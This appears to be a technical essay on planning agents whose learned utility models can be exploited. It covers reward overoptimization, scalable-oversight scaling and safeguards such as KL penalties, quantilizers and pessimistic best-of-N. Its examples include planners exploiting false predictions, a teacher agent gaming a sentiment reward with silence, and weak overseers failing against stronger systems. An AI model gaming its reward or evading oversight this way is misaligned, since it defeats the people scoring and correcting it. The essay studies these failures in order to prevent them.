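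There is good evidence that false futures do harm. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner called RP1 for a simulated robot arm that has to move a cube. They found that LeWorldModel sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after the gripper had missed it, and RP1 chose plans that relied on this. They added recordings of RP1's own attempts to the world model's training data and then retrained RP1. Its success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM. (An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of these trials, so the improvements are larger than they look.)

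Better predictions probably can't remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that does better in the real world. If an agent may change its policy over time, every world model that doesn't rank all policies in exactly their true order is exploitable, apart from trivial cases where all policies are equally good. The proof shows only that a wrongly ranked pair exists, not that a planner would find it or lose much by it. The paper also derives a horizon within which the loss stays below a chosen limit.

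*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that for every such mistake, some wrong reward function would cause the same mistake in an agent with perfect predictions. The reverse isn't true. For example, if the reward depends only on which action the agent takes, errors about where actions lead can't change the ranking of policies, but a wrong reward can reverse it. So improving the world model would have no effect on some scoring errors.

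The third effect is easiest to see in world models that generate video, because they can produce many futures for one plan. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drops an open bag from high above a table. The contents may spill, but a builder who samples only a few videos may never see that happen. The paper's method steers the video towards an event that the user describes in words, by adjusting the random noise from which the world model generates it. The noise is kept statistically ordinary so that the video stays plausible. On driving and robot tasks, the system detected 94% of serious outcomes with this method, up from 54%. Using the results to choose actions raised a robot's success rate from 39% to 71%.

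More futures clearly helped in that experiment. But somebody had named each bad event in advance, and a general vision-language model only had to judge whether it had happened. A utility model in a planning agent has to score events that nobody named, and the experiment doesn't test whether it could.

### The dispute over matched scaling

Millidge hopes that utility models will generalize well, assuming the builder uses the same kind of neural network and training for them as for the rest of the agent. He adds that the utility model must also grow with the world model. Otherwise the agent will eventually predict futures that its utility model is too crude to evaluate, and its incoherent plans will keep it from becoming more capable. He concedes that utility models might scale much worse than other abilities, either because examples of what people value are too scarce or because values are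 harder to model, but he sees no clear evidence that they do.

Others think the utility model can inherit much of the world model's improvement. In an online discussion, one participant argued that any good utility function refers to concepts in the world model, and so benefits when those concepts improve. If the grower wants healthy plants, a world model that has learned to recognize root disease gives "healthy plants" a more accurate meaning. A critic replied that this only makes a better utility function possible in principle, and that nobody may understand the new world model well enough to use it. The first participant agreed that the benefit isn't automatic. The builder needs a procedure for finding the right concepts again after each update, which the participant considered the core problem of alignment.

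*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes such a procedure. The builder trains a world model only to predict observations, then locates a particular person, the operator, inside it. A second program infers the operator's utility function from what the world model predicts the operator would do in various situations. The program rates a utility function as more plausible if the function is simple and if few random policies would score higher on it than the operator's policy does. If only 1 in 1,000 random ways of running the greenhouse would produce more ripe tomatoes than the grower's way, "ripe tomatoes" is a plausible goal. As the world model learns more about the grower, the inferred goal should become more accurate without any new ratings.

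The proposal lists serious objections to itself. Nobody knows how to find the part of a neural network that represents a particular person's decisions. The program might find other things that pursue simpler goals more competently than people do, such as chess programs, evolution or thermometers. The world model's concepts may be very different from ours, in which case a utility function that is simple in its terms could be strange in ours. And people may not have anything close to a utility function. The idea had been tried only on a very small example.

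Even a perfect inferred utility function would be enough only if the agent kept consulting it. An agent trained to act without planning can learn a different goal even when its rewards are correct. In the game CoinRun, for example, agents were rewarded for reaching a coin that was usually at the end of the level, and they learned to run to the end wherever the coin was.

The critics mainly argue that observations correct a system's predictions but not its values. In the greenhouse, the thermometer exposes a wrong prediction within the hour, but a wrong score can last all summer unless the grower checks it. This argument seems right, and it weakens Millidge's case more than he acknowledges. Two networks with the same architecture will not generalize equally well if one gets a correction every hour and the other was trained on 2,000 ratings some years ago.

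### The TwoRoom experiments

TwoRoom is a simulated arena of two rooms joined by a door, where a dot has to reach the position shown in a goal picture. LeWorldModel converts each picture into 192 numbers. The planner plans 25 steps ahead and scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the 192 numbers it predicts and those of the goal picture, with smaller distances being better. It searches using the cross-entropy method, which samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 best, samples new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times.

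*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three trained versions of this world model, including the one its creators released (the middle row). A model with a prediction error of 1 would do no better than assuming that nothing moves.

| One-step prediction error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away, 50 steps allowed | Success, goal 100 steps away, 150 steps allowed |
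|---|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

The versions that predicted better were more successful at short range, but at long range the version with the worst predictions was by far the best planner. With 50 steps allowed, the two more accurate versions finished further from the goal on average than an agent moving at random.

The follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), looked for the cause in the 0.116 version. Its predictions were good enough. Even 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looked, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. The score was the problem:

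| True distance between two positions | Average distance between their 192 numbers |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 120–150 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The score barely changes beyond 80 units, and beyond about 120 units the trend reverses, so the agent can improve its score by moving away from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failed long-range trials, the dot ended further from the goal than it had started. The error was systematic, as it is in the greenhouse, whereas Millidge expects incoherent behaviour.

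Singh then kept the world model unchanged and tried two replacements for the score. One used a linear formula to estimate the dot's position from the 192 numbers, then measured the distance to the goal's position. It raised long-range success from 26% to 88%. The other used a small neural network trained on pairs of recorded pictures to estimate how many steps apart they were. It succeeded 98% of the time at both long and short range. When both were tested on the same 50 long-range trials, it solved 37 that the original score had failed and failed one that the original had solved.

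The network's estimates matched straight-line distance less closely than the linear formula's did, but they led to better plans because they accounted for the wall. For positions equally far apart, the network's estimate was 24% higher if the wall lay between them, while the original score was 4% lower. The planner needed an estimate of travel time, which is a kind of value.

The agent's planning horizon was 25 steps throughout, so the drop from 94% to 26% for distant goals could be mistaken for an effect of the horizon limit.

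The experiments also measured how much it helps when imagined states are close to real ones. The network had learned from real pictures but had to score predicted ones, which increased the average error in its step estimates by 3% with the 0.116 world model and by 74% with the 0.410 world model. Training the network on predicted pictures as well cut the 74% increase to 11%, but long-range success with that world model reached only 34%, compared with 70% for the linear formula. So a flexible utility model may need a better world model than a simple one does.

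Across the four versions compared, success rates follow the same order as the quality of the score, measured by its rank correlation with true distance. The correlations were 0.87, 0.85, 0.45 and 0.42, and the success rates were 80%, 66%, 26% and 14%. The follow-up states that success rises in exactly the opposite order to prediction accuracy, but this is not quite right. The three versions with reported prediction errors of 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116 had success rates of 80%, 14% and 26%, so the most accurate version did not have the lowest success rate. The fourth version has no reported prediction error.

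The experiments can't show that better prediction makes scores worse, because they used only one environment and one training run per version, and the versions differed in other ways. The two accurate versions, for example, took three past pictures as input, while the least accurate took one. Singh also didn't try the new scores on the 0.829 version, so it's unknown whether accurate world models plan better than inaccurate ones when all have good scores. The first study gives another reason for caution. In a carefully planned test with one version of the world model, success was 39 points higher for goals in the same room than for equally distant goals in the other room, but the difference disappeared with another version.

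The jump from 26% to 98% is much stronger evidence, because only the score changed. It supports part of the view that utility can inherit the world model's improvements, since the 192 numbers already contained the dot's position, accurate to about 1.7 units, and a small addition was enough to use it. The utility model needed better training more than greater size. But any recording could supply the training data for that addition, because it shows how many steps apart two pictures are. Learning how much a grower likes a greenhouse at 38 °C would require data that recordings don't contain.

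### Why perfect prediction doesn't determine the score

A theorem by Sommer and Schilling shows that the problem in TwoRoom could occur even with perfect predictions. Suppose a world model predicts exactly, and a state and two different goals don't lie on one line in its internal representation. Then there are two equally exact world models that differ on which goal is closer, by as large a factor as you like.

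The proof amounts to a change of units. Suppose the goal is a greenhouse at 20 °C and 60% humidity. One plan ends at 22 °C and 60%, and another at 20 °C and 65%. If the world model stores humidity in percentage points, the plans miss the goal by 2 and 5, so the first is closer. If it stores humidity as a fraction, they miss by 2 and 0.05, so the second is closer. Both world models predict the same greenhouse. In general, if *E* turns a state into internal numbers, *h* predicts the next numbers after an action *a*, and *A* is any invertible matrix, then

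*E*′(*s*) = *A E*(*s*) and *h*′(*z*, *a*) = *A h*(*A*⁻¹*z*, *a*)

make exactly the same predictions in new coordinates. Training for prediction alone gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

The theorem covers scores that measure straight-line distance between internal states. It explains why an existing utility model can fail after a world model update that leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, if the utility model learned from humidity in percentage points and the update stores 65% as 0.65, the utility model will treat that value as extremely dry air. The theorem doesn't show that straight-line distances are usually bad scores, or that a utility model trained on ratings would fail, since training can adjust to whatever units the world model uses.

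Sommer and Schilling tried replacing distance with a learned critic, which estimates how many steps remain to the goal. They gave the same cross-entropy search either score on three tasks. (Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to match a target pose.)

| Task | LeWorldModel: distance, then critic | PLDM: distance, then critic |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, goal 25 steps away | 84.0% → 100.0% | 93.3% → 100.0% |
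| TwoRoom, goal 100 steps away | 13.3% → 73.0% | 52.0% → 49.3% |
| Cube, goal 100 steps away | 58.0% → 77.7% | 58.7% → 69.3% |
| Reacher | 98.7% → 88.0% | 96.7% → 75.3% |

The critic helped most where distance had worked poorly, and it hurt performance on Reacher, where distance already worked well. On long-range TwoRoom, it did much better than distance with one world model and slightly worse with the other.

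The 49.3% may be due to the standard search rather than the critic, since RP1 reached 94.0% with the same critic and world model. However, Sommer and Schilling had to train RP1 separately for each world model and each distance to the goal. A builder who uses a learned planner may therefore have to retrain it as well as the utility model after an update.

*Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points to another reason a critic can fall behind the world model. The critic often learns from states the agent visits without searching, but a search through a better world model leads to different states. More accurate predictions from the world model don't correct this mismatch.

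### Whether prediction or scoring fails more often

To find out how much perfect prediction would help, a builder can carry out the candidate plans and score the actual outcomes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, did this in simulation for four tasks. They took 64 plans from the last round of each search and measured how far the top-scoring plan fell short of the best one. On their scale, 0 means the top-scoring plan is always the best one, and 1 means it is no better than a plan picked at random. The table gives the results for the JEPA-WM world model.

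| Task | Scoring the predicted outcome | Scoring the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall (get past a wall through a door) | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Push-T (push a block into place) | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| MetaWorld (reach around a wall with a robot arm) | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Perfect prediction would solve nearly the whole problem in PointMaze but very little of it in Push-T, where the score itself doesn't separate good outcomes from slightly worse ones. Because the same score works in one task and fails in another, a builder has to run this comparison on the task at hand, which is easy if a simulator exists.

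Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, give the strongest evidence that prediction is usually weaker than scoring. On tasks including TwoRoom and Push-T, they counted how often the planner chose wrongly and checked whether scoring the real outcomes would have led to a good choice. Prediction failures were more common than scoring failures in every combination of task and world model, occurring in 28% to 94% of starting states, compared with 0% to 20% for scoring failures.

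These results seem to conflict with the others. For TwoRoom, the likely reason is that Lu and colleagues compared outcomes after only 25 steps, while the score fails mainly at long distances. For Push-T, Lu and colleagues counted a choice as good if it came within a set margin of the best candidate, while Zhang and Li measured the average shortfall among candidates from a smaller search. These differences may not explain the whole gap.

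Yet Lu and colleagues found that better prediction often didn't improve planning. They trained the world models further in 18 combinations of task, model and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but the planner's choices improved significantly in only seven. Error fell by 23% in one case from the Push-T task and one from the cube task. In the Push-T case, this closed half the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. In the cube case, it changed 80% of the choices but made about as many worse as better.

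Lu and colleagues' explanation is that all the plans share much of the prediction error, which therefore doesn't affect the choice. If the greenhouse's world model predicted every end state 1 °C too warm, training away this error would improve only the predictions. Lu and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the predicted costs to match the true ones as closely as possible, and call the largest remaining error the decision-relevant residual. The chosen plan's cost exceeds the lowest available cost by at most twice this residual. In their tests, better choices correlated more strongly with reductions in a closely related measure (rank correlation 0.82) than with reductions in prediction error (0.61).

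The same idea suggests training three world models and averaging their scores, instead of training one for three times as long, so that errors peculiar to one model partly cancel. This led to better choices in 14 of the 18 combinations. But averaging does not reduce errors that all three models share, including any error in a score they have in common.

### What a larger judge adds

Most evidence about the size of utility models comes from language models trained against a learned judge. Making the language model (the "policy") larger raises much the same question as improving a world model, because the judge stays the same while the system it judges becomes more capable.

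Gao, Schulman and Hilton did the classic study of overoptimization in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. As they optimized a policy against a small reward model, the policy's score from the gold model rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the decline and led to a higher peak. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimization, but they didn't overoptimize noticeably more. That last result counts against a strict rule that the reward model must grow with the policy, though the models were small by current standards.

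Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) repeated the exercise with story-writing models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reference was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used those judges to train the writing models. The ratings below are averages of each writing model's five best results, on the Elo scale used in chess.

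| Judge's parameters | Writer's parameters | Rating by the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1,467 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1,513 |
| 14 billion | 4 billion | 1,630 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1,645 |

Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the writer. Across all runs with this type of judge, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points, which on the usual scale means the reference would prefer the higher-rated writer's story about 69% of the time. But doubling the writer's size helped at least as much, and a writer twice as large as its judge got the highest rating in the table.

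These judges gave only a verdict. Raychev and colleagues also trained judges that reason in writing first, and the mismatch did matter for those judges. The smallest writers' ratings were still near their peak when training ended after about 460 steps. Ratings peaked at around step 320 for the writer with 4 billion parameters and around step 130 for the one with 8 billion, then fell. The larger writers may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiment didn't test this.

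At every size, the reasoning judges had been more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but they produced the worse writer in seven of eight comparisons. A builder who enlarges a utility model and checks only its accuracy on old examples could therefore choose the wrong model.

The ratings warrant some scepticism because the reference is a learned model from the same family as the judges and may share their preferences. In one highly rated set of stories, 94% began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare the two kinds of writer, it chose the higher-rated kind in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

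*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) modelled a weaker system's supervision of a stronger one as a game between them. When the stronger system led by 400 Elo points, enough to win about ten games in eleven between ordinary players, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game. In the other three games, which included finding a hidden flaw in a program, it succeeded 9.4% to 13.5% of the time. The rates fell further for even stronger systems. An overseer facing a deliberate opponent has a harder job than a utility model scoring plans, so these figures are probably pessimistic for a planning agent.

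Scale also helps with some judgements more than others. In 2025, the *WorldPM* project trained preference models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. Larger models were steadily better at detecting deliberately misleading answers, and the largest improved at questions with a definite right answer. Size made no consistent difference on matters of subjective taste. If a utility model has to learn what one grower likes, a bigger network may not help much.

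### How many judgements a longer plan needs

The number of judgements limits a utility model whatever its size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how much an agent can gain from *M* comparisons. The agent starts from a reference policy that chooses without regard to reward, and *K* measures how far it moves away from that policy. An agent that always does what the reference policy would do one time in *N* has *K* = log *N*. The rewards of possible outcomes are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and *p* is the share of outcomes that are available in a given situation. The average gain is then at most

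σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds log(1 + 2*pM*), moving further from the reference policy can't raise this limit and may lead to overoptimization.

The formula can be applied to the planning horizon. Suppose, as in the earlier example of whole-trajectory ratings, that the sampled behaviour matches the plan with probability 0.5 at each step. A plan of *H* steps then has *K* = *H* · log 2. With *p* = 0.01:

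| Steps in the plan | *K* | Largest possible gain | Comparisons needed to allow that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.6σ | 1,550 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.7σ | 51,000 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 5.3σ | 52 million |

Doubling the horizon from ten steps to twenty raises the possible gain by 41% and multiplies the comparisons needed by about a thousand.

These numbers are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume independent rewards. Under that assumption, comparing two outcomes gives no information about a third, whereas a real utility model generalizes. But experiments showed the same general pattern. Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labeled pairs. Gains grew with the square root of the logarithm of *M* at all three sizes, and the formula explained 97% to 99%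 of the variation. Even the larger judges got sharply diminishing returns from each additional comparison.

The builder of the greenhouse has 2,000 ratings and can't get 52 million. Under these assumptions, 2,000 comparisons would support a *K* of about 3.7, which is just over five steps if the sampled behaviour matches the plan half the time at each step. If the plans stay closer to what the grower usually does, *K* grows more slowly and the same number of comparisons supports a longer horizon. With 90% agreement at each step, that horizon would be 35 steps.

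## Keeping the planner among states the utility model can judge

The grower's ratings support longer plans that stay close to ordinary behaviour, so a builder may want to enforce that closeness. Shortening the horizon is a crude way to do this, because an agent can still reach 38 °C in short steps. Other methods penalise unusual behaviour, limit how selective the search can be, or lower scores that the utility model has little basis for. All of these methods reject some good plans along with the bad ones.

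### A penalty for departing from a reference behaviour

The most common constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Write π₀(*x*) for the probability that some reference behaviour would produce plan *x*, and π(*x*) for the probability that the agent chooses it. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*x*) · log[π(*x*) / π₀(*x*)].

The KL divergence of the agent's policy from a reference policy is zero when the two behave identically, and infinite if the agent ever does something the reference never does. The agent maximizes its average score minus β times this divergence. Chatbot developers routinely include such a penalty when they train against a reward model, with the original language model as the reference.

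*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the solution. The best policy under the penalty is

π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · exp(*û*(*x*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference acts as the prior in Bayes' rule and the score acts as the evidence.

In the greenhouse example, suppose the reference is a model of the grower's routine. It assigns a 70% probability to the day ending at 20 °C, almost 30% to 26 °C, and 1 in 10,000 to 38 °C, because there is too little data to rule 38 °C out.

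| β | KL divergence | Chance of 38 °C | Average score | Grower's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.01% | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.4% | 6.00 | 5.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 11% | 6.68 | 5.88 |
| 0.25 | 8.97 | 98% | 9.45 | 2.08 |

At β = 1 the penalty keeps the planner among states the utility model can judge. At β = 0.25 it has almost no effect, although the average score rises with each row down the table.

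### Scoring errors that defeat the penalty

A KL penalty is least reliable when very large scoring errors are fairly common. Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if scores under the reference behaviour are heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. When scoring errors cause the heavy tail, these policies may be no better than the reference in true utility.

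The policy nearly always behaves normally but very occasionally picks a plan with an enormous scoring error. To raise the average score by 10 points, it can pick plans with errors larger than *t* in a fraction 10/*t* of cases. How far this makes the policy diverge from its normal behavior depends on how rare such errors were to begin with. The table compares errors that exceed *t* with probability 1/*t*³ (a power law) and errors that exceed *t* with probability e^(−*t*) (a light tail).

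| Error sought | How often the policy seeks it | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Under the power law, the penalty for the same gain shrinks as the errors get larger, until it is negligible. The penalty stays at about 10 under the exponential, however large the errors are.

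Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and true utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. Independence is a strong condition, though. In one of their examples, the score is exactly right for very good and very bad options but noisy for mediocre ones, so a hard search fills the top of the ranking with mediocre options.

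Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language and mostly didn't find them. Scores for 16,000 ordinary pieces of generated text were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text that one model overrated, but what they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts. Because Gao and colleagues had seen overoptimization in reward models of this general kind, Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors depend on true utility.

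A score with a fixed range, like the grower's 0 to 10, can't have a heavy tail, so this particular failure can't happen in the greenhouse, though the previous table shows that an ordinary one still can. Capping a score may also distort it. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with a capped reward, which would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

### When the reference is only a prediction

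The reference is usually a model trained to predict trusted behaviour, because nobody has the exact probabilities of what a trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this weakens the safeguard in new situations, where it is most needed. A careful predictor has to spread its probability widely there, including over actions the person would never take. The agent can then take one of those actions while staying close to the predictor.

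In the first hailstorm in the greenhouse's records, the predictor would have no examples of how the grower responds to hail, so it would give even a simple rule like "heat in every hour from now on" a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that adopts the rule would then have a total KL divergence of at most log 1,000, or 6.9. This limit is the same whether the agent follows the rule for six hours or six months, because each hour of heating is more evidence for the rule and raises the probability the predictor gives to heating in the next hour.

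Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours short ones. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy can score nearly the maximum while its KL divergence from the predictor is bounded mainly by the length of the shortest program that describes the utility function and the unprecedented event. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. This happens extraordinarily slowly, so the safe KL limit hardly grows.

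No real system predicts in this idealized way, so they also ran an experiment. A language model played a teacher in a conversation, and a sentiment classifier rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation, measured from the original model. With a budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, the original model assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added little KL divergence.

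With a budget of 10, the teacher did much the same, though less completely. That budget corresponds to behaviour that the reference would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one conversation in 22,000. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the original teacher's conversations to the budget-10 agent's 85% of the time and to the budget-20 agent's 89% of the time.

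Lengthening the conversations without changing the total budget did not make the silences rarer, and at a budget of 20 it made them more frequent. If the penalty is set per step, a long plan has plenty of budget for one bad turn at the start, so the limit should apply to the whole plan.

Still, limiting KL divergence is better than limiting total variation distance, even with a perfect reference. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event. Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting it allows only the highest-scoring actions to become more likely.

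Their own proposal is to replace the single predictor with all the predictors that remain plausible, and to give each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. For example:

| Predictor | Heat | Hold | Vent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Lowest | 0% | 30% | 20% |

The last row adds up to only 50%, and the agent asks the grower for help the remaining 50% of the time. If one of the plausible predictors is right, an agent that stays close to the last row is at least as close to the grower's true behaviour. The theory also implies that requests for help become rare over time. Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a realistic system. A handful of trained models could stand in for the full set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument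 that those models cover everything relevant.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

A quantilizer limits the search itself. The agent takes the plans that the reference behaviour would produce, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, weighting each plan by how often the reference behaviour produces it. The idea came from Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced it in *New paper* (2015).

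No plan then becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the reference, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/*q*) · expected cost under the reference.

Suppose that the grower's ordinary plans have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the crop, and that the scores are normally distributed:

| Fraction *q* | Average score of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest possible chance of killing the crop |
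|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 100% |

The risk rises tenfold with each row of the table, while each additional gain in score is smaller than the last. Most of the benefit comes from mild selection, so a builder has little reason to select much harder.

The bound is attractive because it covers harms nobody has thought of and holds however bad the utility model is. But it requires ordinary behaviour to be safe on average. If an ordinary plan carries a tiny risk of enormous harm, a hundred times that risk may be unacceptable. The side effects of a powerful agent's actions could carry this kind of risk, and then nobody knows the average cost under the reference.

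The builder also has to apply *q* to whole plans. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions separately each hour for six hours can make a particular six-hour plan up to a million times as likely as before. Expected harm can also accumulate over repeated plans, but its bound grows more slowly. For a hundred plans, it is at most a hundred times the bound for one, provided that the reference stays as safe in the states the earlier plans lead to.

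Choosing from the top fraction *q* of ordinary plans gives a KL divergence of log(1/*q*), which links this constraint to the number of labels. By Aouad and colleagues' formula, the grower's 2,000 comparisons supported a divergence of about 3.7, which corresponds to choosing from the top 1 in 40 ordinary plans.

### Taking the best of N samples

Many systems skip the random choice. They draw *N* candidates from the reference behaviour and take the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N*. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when this begins to fail. Their bound on how far the result falls short of a good comparison policy is, up to a constant factor,

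*R* · *C* · log(*R*/ε) / *N* + √(*N* · ε²).

Here *R* is the range of the scores, and ε² is the average squared scoring error on samples from the reference. *C* measures how well the reference covers the comparison policy's choices. For example, if that policy picks evenly among the best tenth of ordinary plans, *C* is 10.

The part before the plus sign is the risk that none of the *N* samples is good, and it falls as *N* grows. The rest comes from overrated samples and rises with *N*. With *R* = 10, *C* = 10, ε = 0.1 and the constant set to 1:

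| Samples | Loss from missing good plans | Loss from overrated plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| 440 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The numbers show only the shape, since the true constant is unknown. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-*N* does lose about √(*N*ε²), so the shape isn't an artefact of a loose proof. They also show that even with the ideal *N*, its loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method has a loss proportional to ε. Best-of-*N* gets close to the best possible result only under a stricter kind of coverage, where no single good plan is very rare under the reference.

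The trouble is that *N* controls two things at once. A larger *N* finds better plans and also searches harder for errors. Huang and colleagues separate them with a method that samples plan *x* with probability

π(*x*) = π₀(*x*) · max{0, (*û*(*x*) − λ)/β},

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent draws *N* candidates and uses their scores to calculate λ. It then goes through candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability that rises with its score, until it accepts one.

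This is the exact solution for a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the squared departures from the reference and so punishes large ones heavily. The difference from the KL solution is that a plan's weight grows in proportion to its score, where the KL weight grows exponentially. With a score range of 10 and β = 1, the χ² rule can make a plan roughly ten times as likely, and the KL rule up to about 22,000 times. In the greenhouse example, with β = 0.25, the KL penalty led to 38 °C 98% of the time. The χ² penalty leads there 0.15% of the time, and the grower's average rating is 6.49. (β doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two formulas, but the χ² agent would heat to 38 °C every time only if β fell to 0.0003.)

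Huang and colleagues call this pessimism because the agent acts as if rare plans were worse than they look. They prove that the loss can be as low as a constant times √(*C*ε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Drawing more samples never raises the loss above the guaranteed level.

The experiments agree with the theory, but the effects are smaller. On school mathematics questions, with a small reward model, taking the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-*N* raised accuracy by 13.1%, slightly more than the pessimistic method's 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and Huang and colleagues reported the pessimistic method at its best setting of β. They suspect that questions with simply right or wrong answers favour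 best-of-*N* because all correct answers count as equally good.

### Subtracting uncertainty from the score

The χ² penalty treats every rare plan alike, including rare plans that the utility model happens to score well. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative and lower the score of each candidate separately:

cautious score = *û*(*x*) − λ · α(*x*),

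where α(*x*) estimates how unfamiliar *x* is to the utility model. To get it, they train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal representation. The network predicts well on answers like those it has seen and badly on others, so its error serves as α. They reversed an older method for exploration, which rewards an agent for visiting places where such a network does badly.

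They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and then took the best of 512 answers on three sets of questions:

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model minus uncertainty | Lowest uncertainty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

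The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer would have worked better. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from typical answers being right more often, or at least being in the right format. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and didn't follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The same penalty would help less where ordinary behaviour is a poor guide.

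The unfamiliarity measure can also get worse when the network behind it predicts better. When Yu and colleagues used a larger network that predicted the representation about twice as accurately, accuracy fell from around 82% to around 79%. The larger network also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so its error no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

The other common measure is disagreement within an ensemble of utility models. Reddy and colleagues used it to decide what to ask people about, and here it lowers a plan's rank:

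cautious score = average score − λ · standard deviation of the scores.

In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, the planner chose one of the ten unfamiliar plans 99% of the time. If the ensemble's disagreement matches the true spread of the errors, a λ of 1 reduces this to about 69%, a λ of 2 to 16% and a λ of 3 to 1%.

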